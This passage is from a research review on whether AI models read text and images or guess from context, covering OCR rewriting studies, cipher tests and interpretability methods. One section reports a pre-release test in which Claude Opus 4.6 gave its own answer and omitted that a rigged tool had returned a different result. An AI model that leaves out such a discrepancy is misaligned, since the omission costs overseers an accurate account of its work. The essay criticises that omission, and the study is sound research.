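| Loss from the substitutions, in points | 11.25 | 3.67 | 0.62 |
| Random letter strings | 19.84% | 42.12% | 61.70% |

The losses fit Bayes' rule, under which the prior counts for more when the evidence from the print is weaker. With the most image tokens, the loss was only 0.62 points, which also serves as a control by showing that the absurd words were legible.

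Misspellings were harder to preserve. When Liang and colleagues swapped two letters in 10% of the words, precision fell by 9.89 points with the fewest image tokens and by 4.18 points with the most. In one case the model turned "ayreadl" back into "already". The two differ only in the order of their letters, and the normal spelling is far more common, so a little uncertainty about the order is enough for the prior to determine the output.

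The results on random strings don't show that most of the model's accuracy at high compression comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition", as Liang and colleagues conclude. In their own example, DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "EYuoV qUtjpy" as "E'vuol u'qtippy", which is no more likely as English than the original and keeps many of its letters. A reader who combines blurred print with knowledge of the language will do far better on English than on random letters, while still using the print. The model also scored only 61.70% on random strings at the setting where it read absurd words almost perfectly. It may handle random strings badly partly because their mix of upper and lower case looks like hardly anything in its training data.

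The strings were readable, since PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that recognises characters in a separate stage, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5% on them. Other models that go directly from image to text varied widely. The largest version of Qwen2.5-VL fell from 98.7% to 56.8%, but the larger MonkeyOCR fell only from 97.4% to 80.0%. A second traditional system scored below 10% even on ordinary text because it treated the whole page as a single block, so the contrast between the two designs depends on one working traditional system.

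Liang and colleagues also fitted more and more text into one image. One story began with a character called Lin Mian seeing a phonograph in a bookstore on Xingfu Road. With 2,500 text tokens in the image, DeepSeek-OCR got the sentence nearly right but changed the road to "Yingxiu Road". With 3,000 it began, "The growth of the Internet has run like a sawmilling machine." With 3,500 it repeated stock phrases, and beyond 8,500 it produced no usable text. When the print provided too little information, the model came close to hallucinating the entire input, which Bever's guesser does not do.

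### Clear print that models still correct

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested how systems read altered text when the print is sharp. They took 500 pages of English text from the web, along with Chinese and Korean pages, and altered about 5% of the characters. They scrambled the inner letters of some words ("sdanartd" for "standard") and replaced letters in others with look-alikes ("stsndord") or random ones. Fifteen systems had to extract the text, with a prompt that did not mention misspellings. These are some of the results for scrambled English words.

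| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the normal spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.69% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46% |

Lee and colleagues sometimes describe the last set of figures as shares of all scrambled words, which makes rewriting seem far more common than it was. Multiplying the two percentages shows that olmOCR restored the normal spelling of at most about 3 scrambled words in 100, and GPT-5.4-mini fewer than 1 in 100. Every system copied most of the nonsense correctly when the print was clear.

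Systems also made more errors on unaltered words. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on these words rose from 0.40% on clean pages to 2.93% on pages with scrambled words. Lee and colleagues suspect that these errors and the restored spellings share a cause, because systems that restored more spellings tended to make more of these errors. But a preference for likely words does not easily explain mistakes on ordinary words, which the context usually favours. The strange text seems to disrupt transcription more generally, so a drop in accuracy on altered pages overstates how much a system guesses.

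Two Qwen models made 30% to 50% fewer extra errors on altered pages when the prompt included a warning about typos and an instruction not to correct anything. Some of the rewriting therefore happened because the original request was unclear. These additions also slightly increased errors on clean pages.

In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read one highlighted word on each page. It restored the normal spelling of 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. Scrambling a long word usually moves more letters, so the print gives stronger evidence against the normal spelling. Sometimes the model gave a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, such as "keto" for "health" on a page about a diet audiobook. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the context leaking into the answer. However, the model gave unrelated words for 2.8%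 of normal words and 3.9% of scrambled ones, so it may have just read the wrong place.

Spelling mistakes in old documents are unplanned conflict tests. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 18 system configurations on 175 microfilmed pages from the period of the Uruguayan dictatorship. Where they could set the prompt, they asked for the original spelling. Qwen 3.6 still corrected the misspelling "avejas", but left "permamentes" unchanged. Another model, Surya, often read unclear print as English words, although the documents were in Spanish.

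Yet the vision-language models were generally more accurate. Qwen 3.6 got a median of 1.72% of characters wrong per page, against 5.74% for the best traditional system. The expectations that lead a model to "correct" a writer's spelling also help it make out damaged print. This has a drawback for historians, because a wrong but plausible name is harder to notice than a garbled one.

Most of the evidence so far comes from small open models, and the results for closed models are mixed. Gemini-3-Flash was as faithful as the traditional systems, while GPT-5.4-mini was not. Both are among their companies' smaller models. *MUDIDI* (2026) tested two larger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on transcribing bilingual dictionaries of languages such as Nahuatl and Shilluk. It did not test text that conflicts with its context, so its scores do not show what either model would write for "Squeaker".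 Rewriting is well established in many small models, but these studies do not show how often the strongest models do it.

### Guessing, or trouble with strange letters?

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, looked more closely at why models fail on altered text. They compared five open vision-language models of at most about 8 billion parameters with two traditional recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken, on texts in Ancient Greek and Arabic. In one test they shuffled the words of each sentence but left every word intact. In another they shuffled the letters across words, keeping only the length of each word. They counted how many more characters each system got wrong than on the unaltered text.

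| Median rise in character errors, in points | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words, traditional recognisers | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.38 to 0.00 |
| Shuffled words, vision-language models | 0.17 to 0.62 | 0.00 to 1.65 |
| Shuffled letters, traditional recognisers | 2.79 to 6.05 | 2.53 to 5.65 |
| Shuffled letters, vision-language models | 12.61 to 42.45 | 10.55 to 26.24 |

Shuffling the letters hurt even the least affected vision-language model more than either traditional recogniser. Shuffling the words made little difference to any system, although it destroys most of a sentence's grammar and sense, so Goodman's syntactic and semantic cues contributed little here. The vision-language models relied instead on familiar spelling, or knowledge of how letters follow one another within a word.

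Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that although this pattern fits a model that repairs odd text towards likely text, the models may just be more sensitive to unfamiliar letter sequences. A person copying out a random string makes more mistakes than usual, even without trying to turn it into a word. The number of errors alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

To get further, they measured how much each piece of a transcription depended on the picture. They ran a model over its own transcription twice, with and without the image, and recorded the probability it gave to each token *t* that it had written. The difference is the image gain:

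gain(*t*) = log *P*(*t* | image, prompt, earlier output) − log *P*(*t* | prompt, earlier output).

Suppose a model, given the image of a page, assigns a probability of 0.6 to a wrong word that it writes. If the word's probability without the image is 0.5, the gain is about 0.18 (using natural logarithms), and the model would probably have written much the same thing without the image. If that probability is 0.08, the gain is about 2.0, so something in the image led the model to the wrong word.

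Two models came close to these two cases. Among errors that replaced one Greek word with another, the median gain was 0.17 for olmOCR-2-7B and 1.97 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so olmOCR's wrong words look like guesses and Qwen's look like misreadings. For errors in accents and similar marks, the medians were much closer, at 1.40 and 1.30. When Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the two kinds of error within the same page, the difference was clear for Qwen and only modest for olmOCR. A smaller Qwen model showed no reliable difference. In Arabic, whole-word errors had a lower median gain than errors in marks for all three models, so the contrast between olmOCR and Qwen did not appear there.

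A model can read the image and still show a low gain. If the earlier text alone gives a word a probability of 0.9, the gain cannot exceed 0.11, even if the model has read every letter. The gain measures whether the image was needed to make the word likely. It is most informative for wrong or surprising words and least informative for predictable ones, for which ordinary accuracy is also not very informative.

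In transcriptions of real scans, when the vision-language models misread an Arabic word, they produced another real word 44.5% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Kraken. Neither a spelling checker nor a proofreader without the scanned page will find such errors.

### Questions about pictures

People also ask vision-language models about charts, diagrams and photographs, and the wording of a question may suggest its answer. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, built a test from 540 images in existing benchmarks. For each image they kept an original question and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new ones. Three drew on the original wording to some degree, and the fourth came from the image alone. Because the images stay the same, any change in accuracy must come from the questions.

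All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.6% on the original questions but 31.6% on these, GPT-5 mini dropped from 61.1% to 33.3%, and the small open model Phi-4 Multimodal dropped from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues see this as a sign that models rely on the wording of questions and on general knowledge.

Their own control makes that interpretation doubtful. They gave six of the open models the questions without the images. On the original questions, these models scored 40% to 69% with the images but only 5% to 9% without them. A model that had answered from the wording would have kept much of its score. Most of the correct answers must therefore have depended on the picture, and the new questions may have been harder. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of Gemini's answers for the hardest set. The control did not include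 the closed models, so it provides no evidence about them.

This is also not a full conflict test. The wording of a question doesn't favour one particular wrong answer, so we can't tell from a wrong answer what the model followed.

*MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories, including medical ones, and recorded whether models noticed. Frontier models often described the missing image and based their answers on that description, at rates that reached 90% to 100%. This is consistent with the low scores in the control above, since a model can answer confidently and still be wrong. The test doesn't show whether the same models ignore images that are present.

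### Ciphers and exact copying

A text-only model cannot misread "Squeaker" as "Square", as DeepSeek-OCR did, but expectation can still affect its answer if it must work something out from the input and does so imperfectly.

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the solution was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable one, even though each coded message has only one correct solution, regardless of how likely it is as English.

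They then ran something close to a conflict test by changing one word in each likely sentence to make it unlikely but still grammatical. One solution was that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". On such messages, both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 gave the likelier sentence more often than the correct one.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. A perfect decoder would find that only one sentence matches the code, so the prior would have no influence. If the model's estimate of the match is noisy, several sentences remain possible and the prior helps to choose between them. The coded message is unambiguous, so the noise comes from the model's decoding. Results on different shifts support this explanation, because GPT-4 decoded well only with shifts it had seen many examples of. It got at least half the messages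 right for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but fewer than 3% for every other shift.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with a newer model, a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems in steps before answering. It did better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable solutions to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning before giving an improbable answer. Working in steps evidently helps but doesn't remove the effect. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) also found that probability influenced models that decoded ciphers step by step, even though each letter can be decoded independently of the others.

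In *Rashid* (2026), a more recent model, GPT-5.1, recovered almost none of the original text from harder ciphers designed to resist it. That experiment did not compare probable solutions with improbable ones, so it doesn't show whether the effect persists. Current models are much more capable than o1's preview version, and if a model decodes without error, its expectations don't change the answer. The 2024 figures are therefore good evidence of how expectation can affect an exact task, but not of how often it does so today.

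Copying seems to be the simplest conflict test for a text-only model, but only when the context predicts something different from the text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) used strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. In one version, each symbol was equally likely at every position, so the context gave no reason to expect one over the other. A model that miscopies such a string has not replaced the text with something more plausible.

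*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) attributes many copying errors to length. Training rewards a model for its average accuracy per token, but a long copy has to be right at every token. A model that copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the rest, will copy 1,000 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time. Copying errors are therefore evidence of guessing only if they lean towards what the context makes likely, as "changed" does.

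### Misspelt and scrambled input

Sperduti (2025) found in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* that few words in a large collection of British English become indistinguishable when the order of their inner letters is lost. Those that do, like "form" and "from", mostly occur in such different contexts that the surrounding words show which one is meant. Versions of BERT trained on scrambled text lost less accuracy than Sperduti expected.

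Misspellings reduce accuracy more when the model has to answer questions. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated the typing errors people make on different languages' keyboards and tested 18 open models. Accuracy fell noticeably, and larger models were not reliably more robust. Further training to follow instructions raised scores on clean text but may have made models more vulnerable to typos.

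Typing errors are a harsher test in Japanese. People usually type it in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so one error can produce characters that look nothing like the intended ones. In an example from *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), typing "knasi" for "kansi" turns part of a word meaning "concerning" into an unrelated character. This removes most of the graphic cue, whereas "hosue" keeps all five letters of "house". The rest of the question, which asks for the correct statement about a named method, may still be enough to recover the meaning. But accuracy fell substantially when the mistake was a wrong key, and much less when characters were replaced with wider versions that differ only in appearance.

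These losses are evidence against reading purely by guessing, as is the slower reading of Rayner's students when letters were jumbled. But a misspelling also changes how the text is split into tokens, and may produce a sequence that was rare in the model's training data. Some of the loss may come from that rarity rather than from missing information.

### What output alone cannot show

GPT-4's "changed" differs from "chanted" by one letter. GPT-4 may have decoded that letter wrongly, or it may have decoded it correctly and then written the more familiar sentence anyway. The output would be the same in either case.

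Correct answers can be just as ambiguous. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses to the same question with and without an image to label responses that may not depend on the image. It treats the label only as a proxy for ignoring the image, because nobody can tell from the output alone that a model has ignored an image it was given. If a model says that a stop sign is red both with and without the photograph, it may have used the photograph, which matched its prediction, or it may have ignored it.

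A researcher could repaint the sign blue and ask again. If the model then says "blue", it can use the picture when the picture contradicts its expectations. But it may have answered differently when the sign was red, by a process that this test doesn't reveal. To identify that process, the researcher would have to measure and change what happens inside the model while it answers the original question.

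## Interventions inside models: is the text used or is the answer guessed?

Researchers can record the activations of an open model, change some of them partway through a run and see what the model then writes. Goodman could not do this with a child reading aloud, so he had to infer how the child was reading from the child's mistakes.

### Finding information with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover a property from a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model still has the word "horse" available when it writes its answer. They collect activations at the answer position from thousands of passages, label each with the word the passage contained, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new passages, the activations contain that information. A probe at the position of "horse" would show very little, since a text-only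 model receives that exact token as input.

A powerful probe can also succeed by memorising which label goes with which word. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. For a task such as telling nouns from verbs, the researcher also labels every word in the vocabulary "noun" or "verb" by tossing a coin, and keeps that label wherever the word appears. The model cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 93% on the random ones, it may have learned the real labels itself. If its score on the random labels is only 60%, most of its success on the real ones must come from how the model's activations are organised.

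Even a probe that passes this check shows only that information is present. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the model doesn't need to plan ahead to produce them.

### Testing whether the model uses it

To test whether a model uses the text, researchers have to change something inside the model. In ablation, they remove a component's output by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many texts. The component is often an attention head. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate attention weights and so can move different information between positions.

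In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. Suppose the model has to copy a sentence that contains "horse". This is the clean run. In the corrupted run, the sentence contains "house" instead. For each run, the researcher takes the model's logit for "horse" minus its logit for "house". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with one activation from the clean run and calculates

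score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the difference is 4.0 in the clean run, "horse" is about 55 times as likely as "house". If it is −2.0 in the corrupted run, "house" is about 7 times as likely as "horse". If the patch raises it to 2.5, the score is (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75, so patching this one activation reversed three-quarters of the drop. The score isn't the activation's share of the computation, because when information passes through one activation and then another, both can score 1.

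Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and patching to study the same question. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and had them write the second, which might end in "night". In the largest models they tested from three families, a probe at the line break could often predict the second line's final word, which was eight tokens away on average. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words.

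Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of completions to the new rhyme. The test used only five pairs of couplets, so the true rate could be from about 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it switched almost none, although replacing the activation at the last word of the first line worked well. The rhyme was present at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma used it from there.

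### Heads that copy the input

Some of the best evidence that models use their input comes from induction heads, which copy earlier tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, explain them with the word "waxwing", which a model may receive as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose the word has appeared once and the text has now reached another "w". An earlier head has already recorded at each position which token came before it, so the position of "ax" holds the information that it followed "w". The induction head at the new "w" attends to that position and makes "ax" more likely to come next. This works equally well for nonsense, which no knowledge of English could predict. A model can also use it to repeat an unusual surname from the top of a letter.

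Feucht and colleagues found that models also have heads that copy whole words or names by meaning. They identified these heads and the token-copying heads by patching, then replaced each type's outputs with averages. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate a list of words or give synonyms. Without the heads that copy meaning, it became worse at translation and synonyms but could still copy nonsense. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for a fourth, Pythia-6.9B, were less clear.

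Removing 32 token-copying heads from Llama-2-7B made it paraphrase text it was supposed to copy. Given a sentence beginning "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B, altered in the same way, rewrote a short program as a different one that does the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people understand written words but lose access to their spelling and sound. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

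The paraphrase also resembles a misreading in Goodman's study, where a boy read "Study word meanings first" as "Study what it means". But the model could only have got the sentence's meaning from its input, so the paraphrase isn't a guess from context. An output with the wrong words can still depend on the text, and this is easy to miss if exact accuracy is the only measure. These examples come from damaged models, so they don't show how often intact ones copy by meaning.

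### Heads that transcribe page images

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, looked for the attention heads that read text from images in three document-transcription models. They matched each correctly transcribed token to the part of the image that showed it. A head scored a hit when its strongest attention fell on that part. They then removed the 20 highest-scoring heads and tested the models on pages they had not used to select those heads. For comparison, they removed random sets of heads with the same number in each layer.

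| Share of characters wrong in running text | Intact | Top 20 heads removed | 20 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-OCR | 3.3% | 33.7% | 8.6% |
| MinerU2.5 | 2.7% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 2.1% | 62.1% | 2.3% |

MinerU2.5 transcribed running text almost as well as before, but its score for transcribing tables fell from 0.98 to 0.51 out of 1. Its errors included "twelve" for "eleven" and, in a table cell, "Allowed" for "Forbidden". Like Goodman's miscues, both are fluent words of the right kind, though "Allowed" reverses the meaning. They look like what a model would write if it could not read the print and relied on context instead. Confirming this would require measuring how likely the same words were without the image.

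In MinerU2.5, half of one head's attention to the image went to the word "Forbidden", but removing only that head did not change the table the model produced. A head's heavy attention to a word is therefore poor evidence that the answer depends on that head.

Huangfu and colleagues also looked for heads that copy from ordinary text by having two general vision-language models retrieve a sentence hidden in a long passage. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the top 20 heads for this task included 13 of the top 20 for transcribing running text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. By chance, two sets of 20 from the model's 336 heads would share about one. Removing the text-copying heads raised errors in transcribing page images from 11% to 62%. Removing the overlapping heads hardly affected the model's answers to questions about which objects were in a photograph, so these heads were not simply important for vision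 in general.

An earlier study, *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025), concluded that text-recognition heads and text-copying heads are distinct. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the heads common to both groups made up 35% of all the heads in either group. If the groups are the same size, this means they share about half their heads, since two lists of 20 with ten heads in common have an overlap of 10 out of 30, or 33%. The overlap was much smaller in InternVL2-8B, at 13%. Baek and colleagues also used a different task, in which models had to find one item in a set of images instead of transcribing everything.

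Their own ablations suggest that the two groups are partly shared. These are the scores for Qwen2-VL-7B:

| 20 heads removed | Questions about document images | Questions about plain text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 |
| Text-recognition heads | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| Text-copying heads | 67.1 | 36.4 |
| Random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 |

The text-copying heads mattered for both kinds of question, while the text-recognition heads mattered mainly for questions about images. In InternVL2-8B, however, removing the text-copying heads barely affected questions about document images, so models may differ in how much they use the same heads for both kinds of question.

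To find out what information the shared heads carry, Huangfu and colleagues made pairs of images that differed in one character, such as "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". They kept the heads' attention weights the same but replaced the information from that character with information from the other image. Across 184 pairs with running text, this moved the logit difference towards the other character by 4.5 on average. The same swap in random heads moved it by 0.7, and swapping information from unrelated parts of the image had almost no effect.

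In the "Score" example, "3" fell from about 144,000 times as likely as "8" to about 850 times, so the model still wrote "3". The shared heads evidently carry some of the information the model gets from the print, and the rest must reach the output in other ways.

### When a stored fact competes with the text

An induction head makes the earlier word more likely, but something else the model has learned may favour a different word. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) creates this conflict with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continues with "Google" if it follows the text and "Apple" if it relies on its training.

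GPT-2 chose the stored fact in 4% of cases, and the larger Pythia-6.9B in 30%. The models chose it more often when it was similar in meaning to the answer in the text, much as a reader might say "pony" when the printed word is "horse".

Ortu and colleagues traced much of the support for the stored fact, "Apple", in GPT-2 to two heads. Unexpectedly, these heads worked mainly by attending to the false word in the prompt, "Google", and making it less likely. They did little to promote "Apple" directly. The model therefore gave the stored fact partly because it used the text to suppress the false word. Removing both heads reduced the share of stored-fact answers from 4.1% to 0.7%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised the share to 50%, and the same change to three heads in Pythia also produced 50%.

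Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced these main findings in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* but found problems with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts the model had learned, but the true answer was GPT-2's top prediction in only 5,179 of 10,000 cases. In many of the other cases, GPT-2 may have had no strong prediction for the text to override. In some subject areas, the true answer was also part of the name in the prompt, so a model could produce the "stored" fact by copying it.

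When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", support for the false answer fell. Some of the original copying may therefore have come from completing a repeated sentence rather than using the instruction to redefine the fact.

The role of individual heads in the conflict varies between models and between inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found far less specialisation, with support for the stored fact spread over many heads. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a study in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory could switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. But there may be a simpler control above the level of individual heads. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work by Minder and colleagues, who trained models to choose between context and prior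 knowledge and found a single direction in one layer's activations that works like a "knob" for the choice.

### The tool that returned 492

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict of this kind, which Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6 while testing it before release. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

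A method for putting activations into words first suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, a method that breaks a model's activations into features and estimates how much each contributed to other features and to the output.

The graph contained features for a number ending in 91 while Claude processed the original problem, and a feature for a number ending in 92 at the tool's result. Both influenced the final answer, but Claude attended more strongly to its earlier answer and gave a number ending in 91.

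Claude had therefore not misread the tool's output. The information that the result ended in 92 was inside the model and contributed to the answer, but the earlier calculation outweighed it. An output alone cannot show whether a model misread the text or gave more weight to something else, as with GPT-4's "changed" for "chanted" in the cipher test.

Claude had calculated 491 from the numbers in the question, so it would also be misleading to call it a plausible guess. The answer did depend on the input, just not on the part the user had asked Claude to report. Trusting a correct calculation over a faulty tool is reasonable, but Claude was wrong to present the answer without saying that the tool had returned a different result.

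### Planning a rhyme before writing it

Models can also represent in advance what they are likely to write. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when Claude Haiku 3.5 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line. Changing that feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6. They took a written description of the activation at the line break and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house". They then altered the activation by adding a pattern based on the difference between the two versions, a technique called steering. The steering succeeded about half the time, and the new line ended in "house" about as often as in "mouse".

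One altered line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The change affected the output, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made words related to mice more likely without giving Claude a coherent new plan.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning. A feature for a future word has to cause the model to produce that word and also affect the words leading up to it. They tested this in Qwen-3 models with openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". To choose "an" over the more common "a", a model needs some information about the noun that follows.

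Several of the models had features for the planned word. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it choose "an" much more often. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models favour anyway.

The planned word thus had the most effect where the model had a strong habit to overcome. The evidence for planning was weaker on rhyming couplets. Steering the two larger models towards a new rhyme worked moderately well, but the words leading up to it suited the new ending no better than the original words did.

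DeLong and colleagues used the same difference between "a" and "an" to study people, but their participants were reading text that someone else had written, whereas Qwen generates its own. This kind of planning predicts output, rather than guessing at input as Goodman described.

### How an intervention can mislead

Ablation can miss a component that matters, because other components may do the same job. Suppose two heads both carry "horse" to the output and either is enough. Removing one changes nothing, but patching one into the corrupted run restores the answer. If the answer depends on both heads, removing one loses it and patching in only one does not restore it, so it helps to run both tests.

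Researchers can also remove or patch heads in larger groups. In Qwen3-VL-2B, Huangfu and colleagues removed the top 20 heads for transcribing tables without affecting retrieval from text. When they removed 27, the model recovered 41% of the hidden sentence, down from 100%. Ma and Rui found no measurable effect from patching single heads at the line break in Gemma, but patching five together switched the rhyme in 46% of completions. Changing more heads also does more general damage, so it becomes more important to compare the results with those from random groups of the same size.

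An intervention can also put a model in a state it would never reach by itself. Attention weights in a head normally add up to 1. If a head gives "Google" a weight of 0.6 and a researcher multiplies it by five, that weight alone becomes 3.0. The result shows that the connection can affect the answer, but not how strongly it does so in normal use.

Replacing an output with its average, as Feucht and colleagues did, is usually less disruptive than setting it to zero. Copying activations from a real run on a nearly identical input is even better, though the patched run still combines parts of two inputs. Another useful check is to change random features by the same amount. When Hanna and Ameisen did this, zeroing random features sometimes made the models worse, but multiplying them did not improve performance. Their success in boosting "an" is therefore more convincing than the damage from removing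 the planning features.

Attribution graphs leave out part of the computation. The version that Hanna and Ameisen used takes the model's attention weights as given, so it can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to one position more than another. It also relies on an added network that only approximates part of each layer.

If Anthropic's graph has the same limitation, that matters in the 491 case, because the explanation depends on Claude attending more strongly to its own answer. The most useful extra test would be to suppress the features for 91 and see whether Claude then reports 492. Repeating this on many problems would show whether the explanation holds beyond one conversation.

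### Do reading and guessing predict different results?

Interventions inside a model can show whether it used the text or guessed the answer, even when the answer is correct and predictable. Suppose a page says "house", the context favours "house" over "horse" by 9 to 1, and the reader says "house". By Bayes' rule, the odds from the context and the odds from the print multiply, so their logarithms add. The table gives the natural logarithm of the odds for "house" for three possible readers, and what would remain if a researcher could remove the contribution of the print or of the context.

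| Reader | Intact | Without the print | Without the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks at the page | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Blurred print, 4 to 1 for "house" | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Clear print, 1,000 to 1 for "house" | 9.1 | 2.2 | 6.9 |

All three readers say "house", but removing the print lowers the figure by 0, 1.4 and 6.9 respectively. A real model might not simply add up its evidence, so an experiment on one would give less tidy results, but it could still detect whether the print contributed to a correct answer.

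Huangfu and colleagues came close to this test when they swapped single characters, because they used only images that the model had transcribed correctly. Their results are good evidence that the model used the print. But in an example like "Score = 3", the context gives little reason to expect one digit over another. Repeating the experiment with predictable words would show whether the model relies less on the print when the context makes a word easy to guess.

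Goodman's claim that the guess comes first needs a further test. Suppose a vision-language model writes "house" where the page has "horse", and a researcher suppresses the model's features for the expected word. If the features for the printed letters also change, expectation affected what the model took from the page, as in Bever's version of the theory. If only the answer changes, the model had the right letters and overrode them, as Claude did with 492. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison on a misread page.

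## Do tools that describe a model's activations read them or guess?

Probes, patching and attribution graphs take a lot of expert work for each new question. A verbalizer is quicker to use. It is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words, so a researcher can read the description or ask a question about it.

But a verbalizer starts out as an ordinary language model, with a strong prior about what usually occurs together. If it receives activations that weakly represent a hospital, it may write that the target (the model under study) is thinking about a patient's diagnosis, even if the target has computed no diagnosis. It may do this because texts about hospitals often mention one. As with reading print, Bayes' rule implies that the less information a verbalizer gets from the activations, the more its prior determines the description.

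A correct description doesn't show where the information came from. The verbalizer may have recovered the target's input text from the activations, or added a fact from its own training. Researchers usually have the input text already, so they mainly want to know what the target has computed from it.

### How verbalizers work

Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. A researcher runs the target on a passage, takes the activation at one token, and inserts it into a second run on a prompt designed to elicit a description, such as "The name of the city is". The usual test inserts the activation at each layer in turn and counts a success if the correct answer appears in any of the outputs.

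Latent interpretation tuning, or LIT, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Its developers, Alexander Pan and colleagues, used conversations in which an instruction gave the target a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The right answer to a question like "What is the assistant's tone?" comes from the instruction. The verbalizer receives the activations of every token at one layer, but not the text.

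Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples so that the verbalizer, or oracle, could answer many kinds of questions. The examples included 64,000 of Pan's questions and 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts. In the other 600,000, the oracle had to produce the words just before or after the place the activations came from. Most of the training therefore teaches the oracle to recover or continue the surrounding text.

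An oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each one, the software adds a target activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖.

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The added part always has the same length as *h*, so activations from different layers are added at a similar scale.

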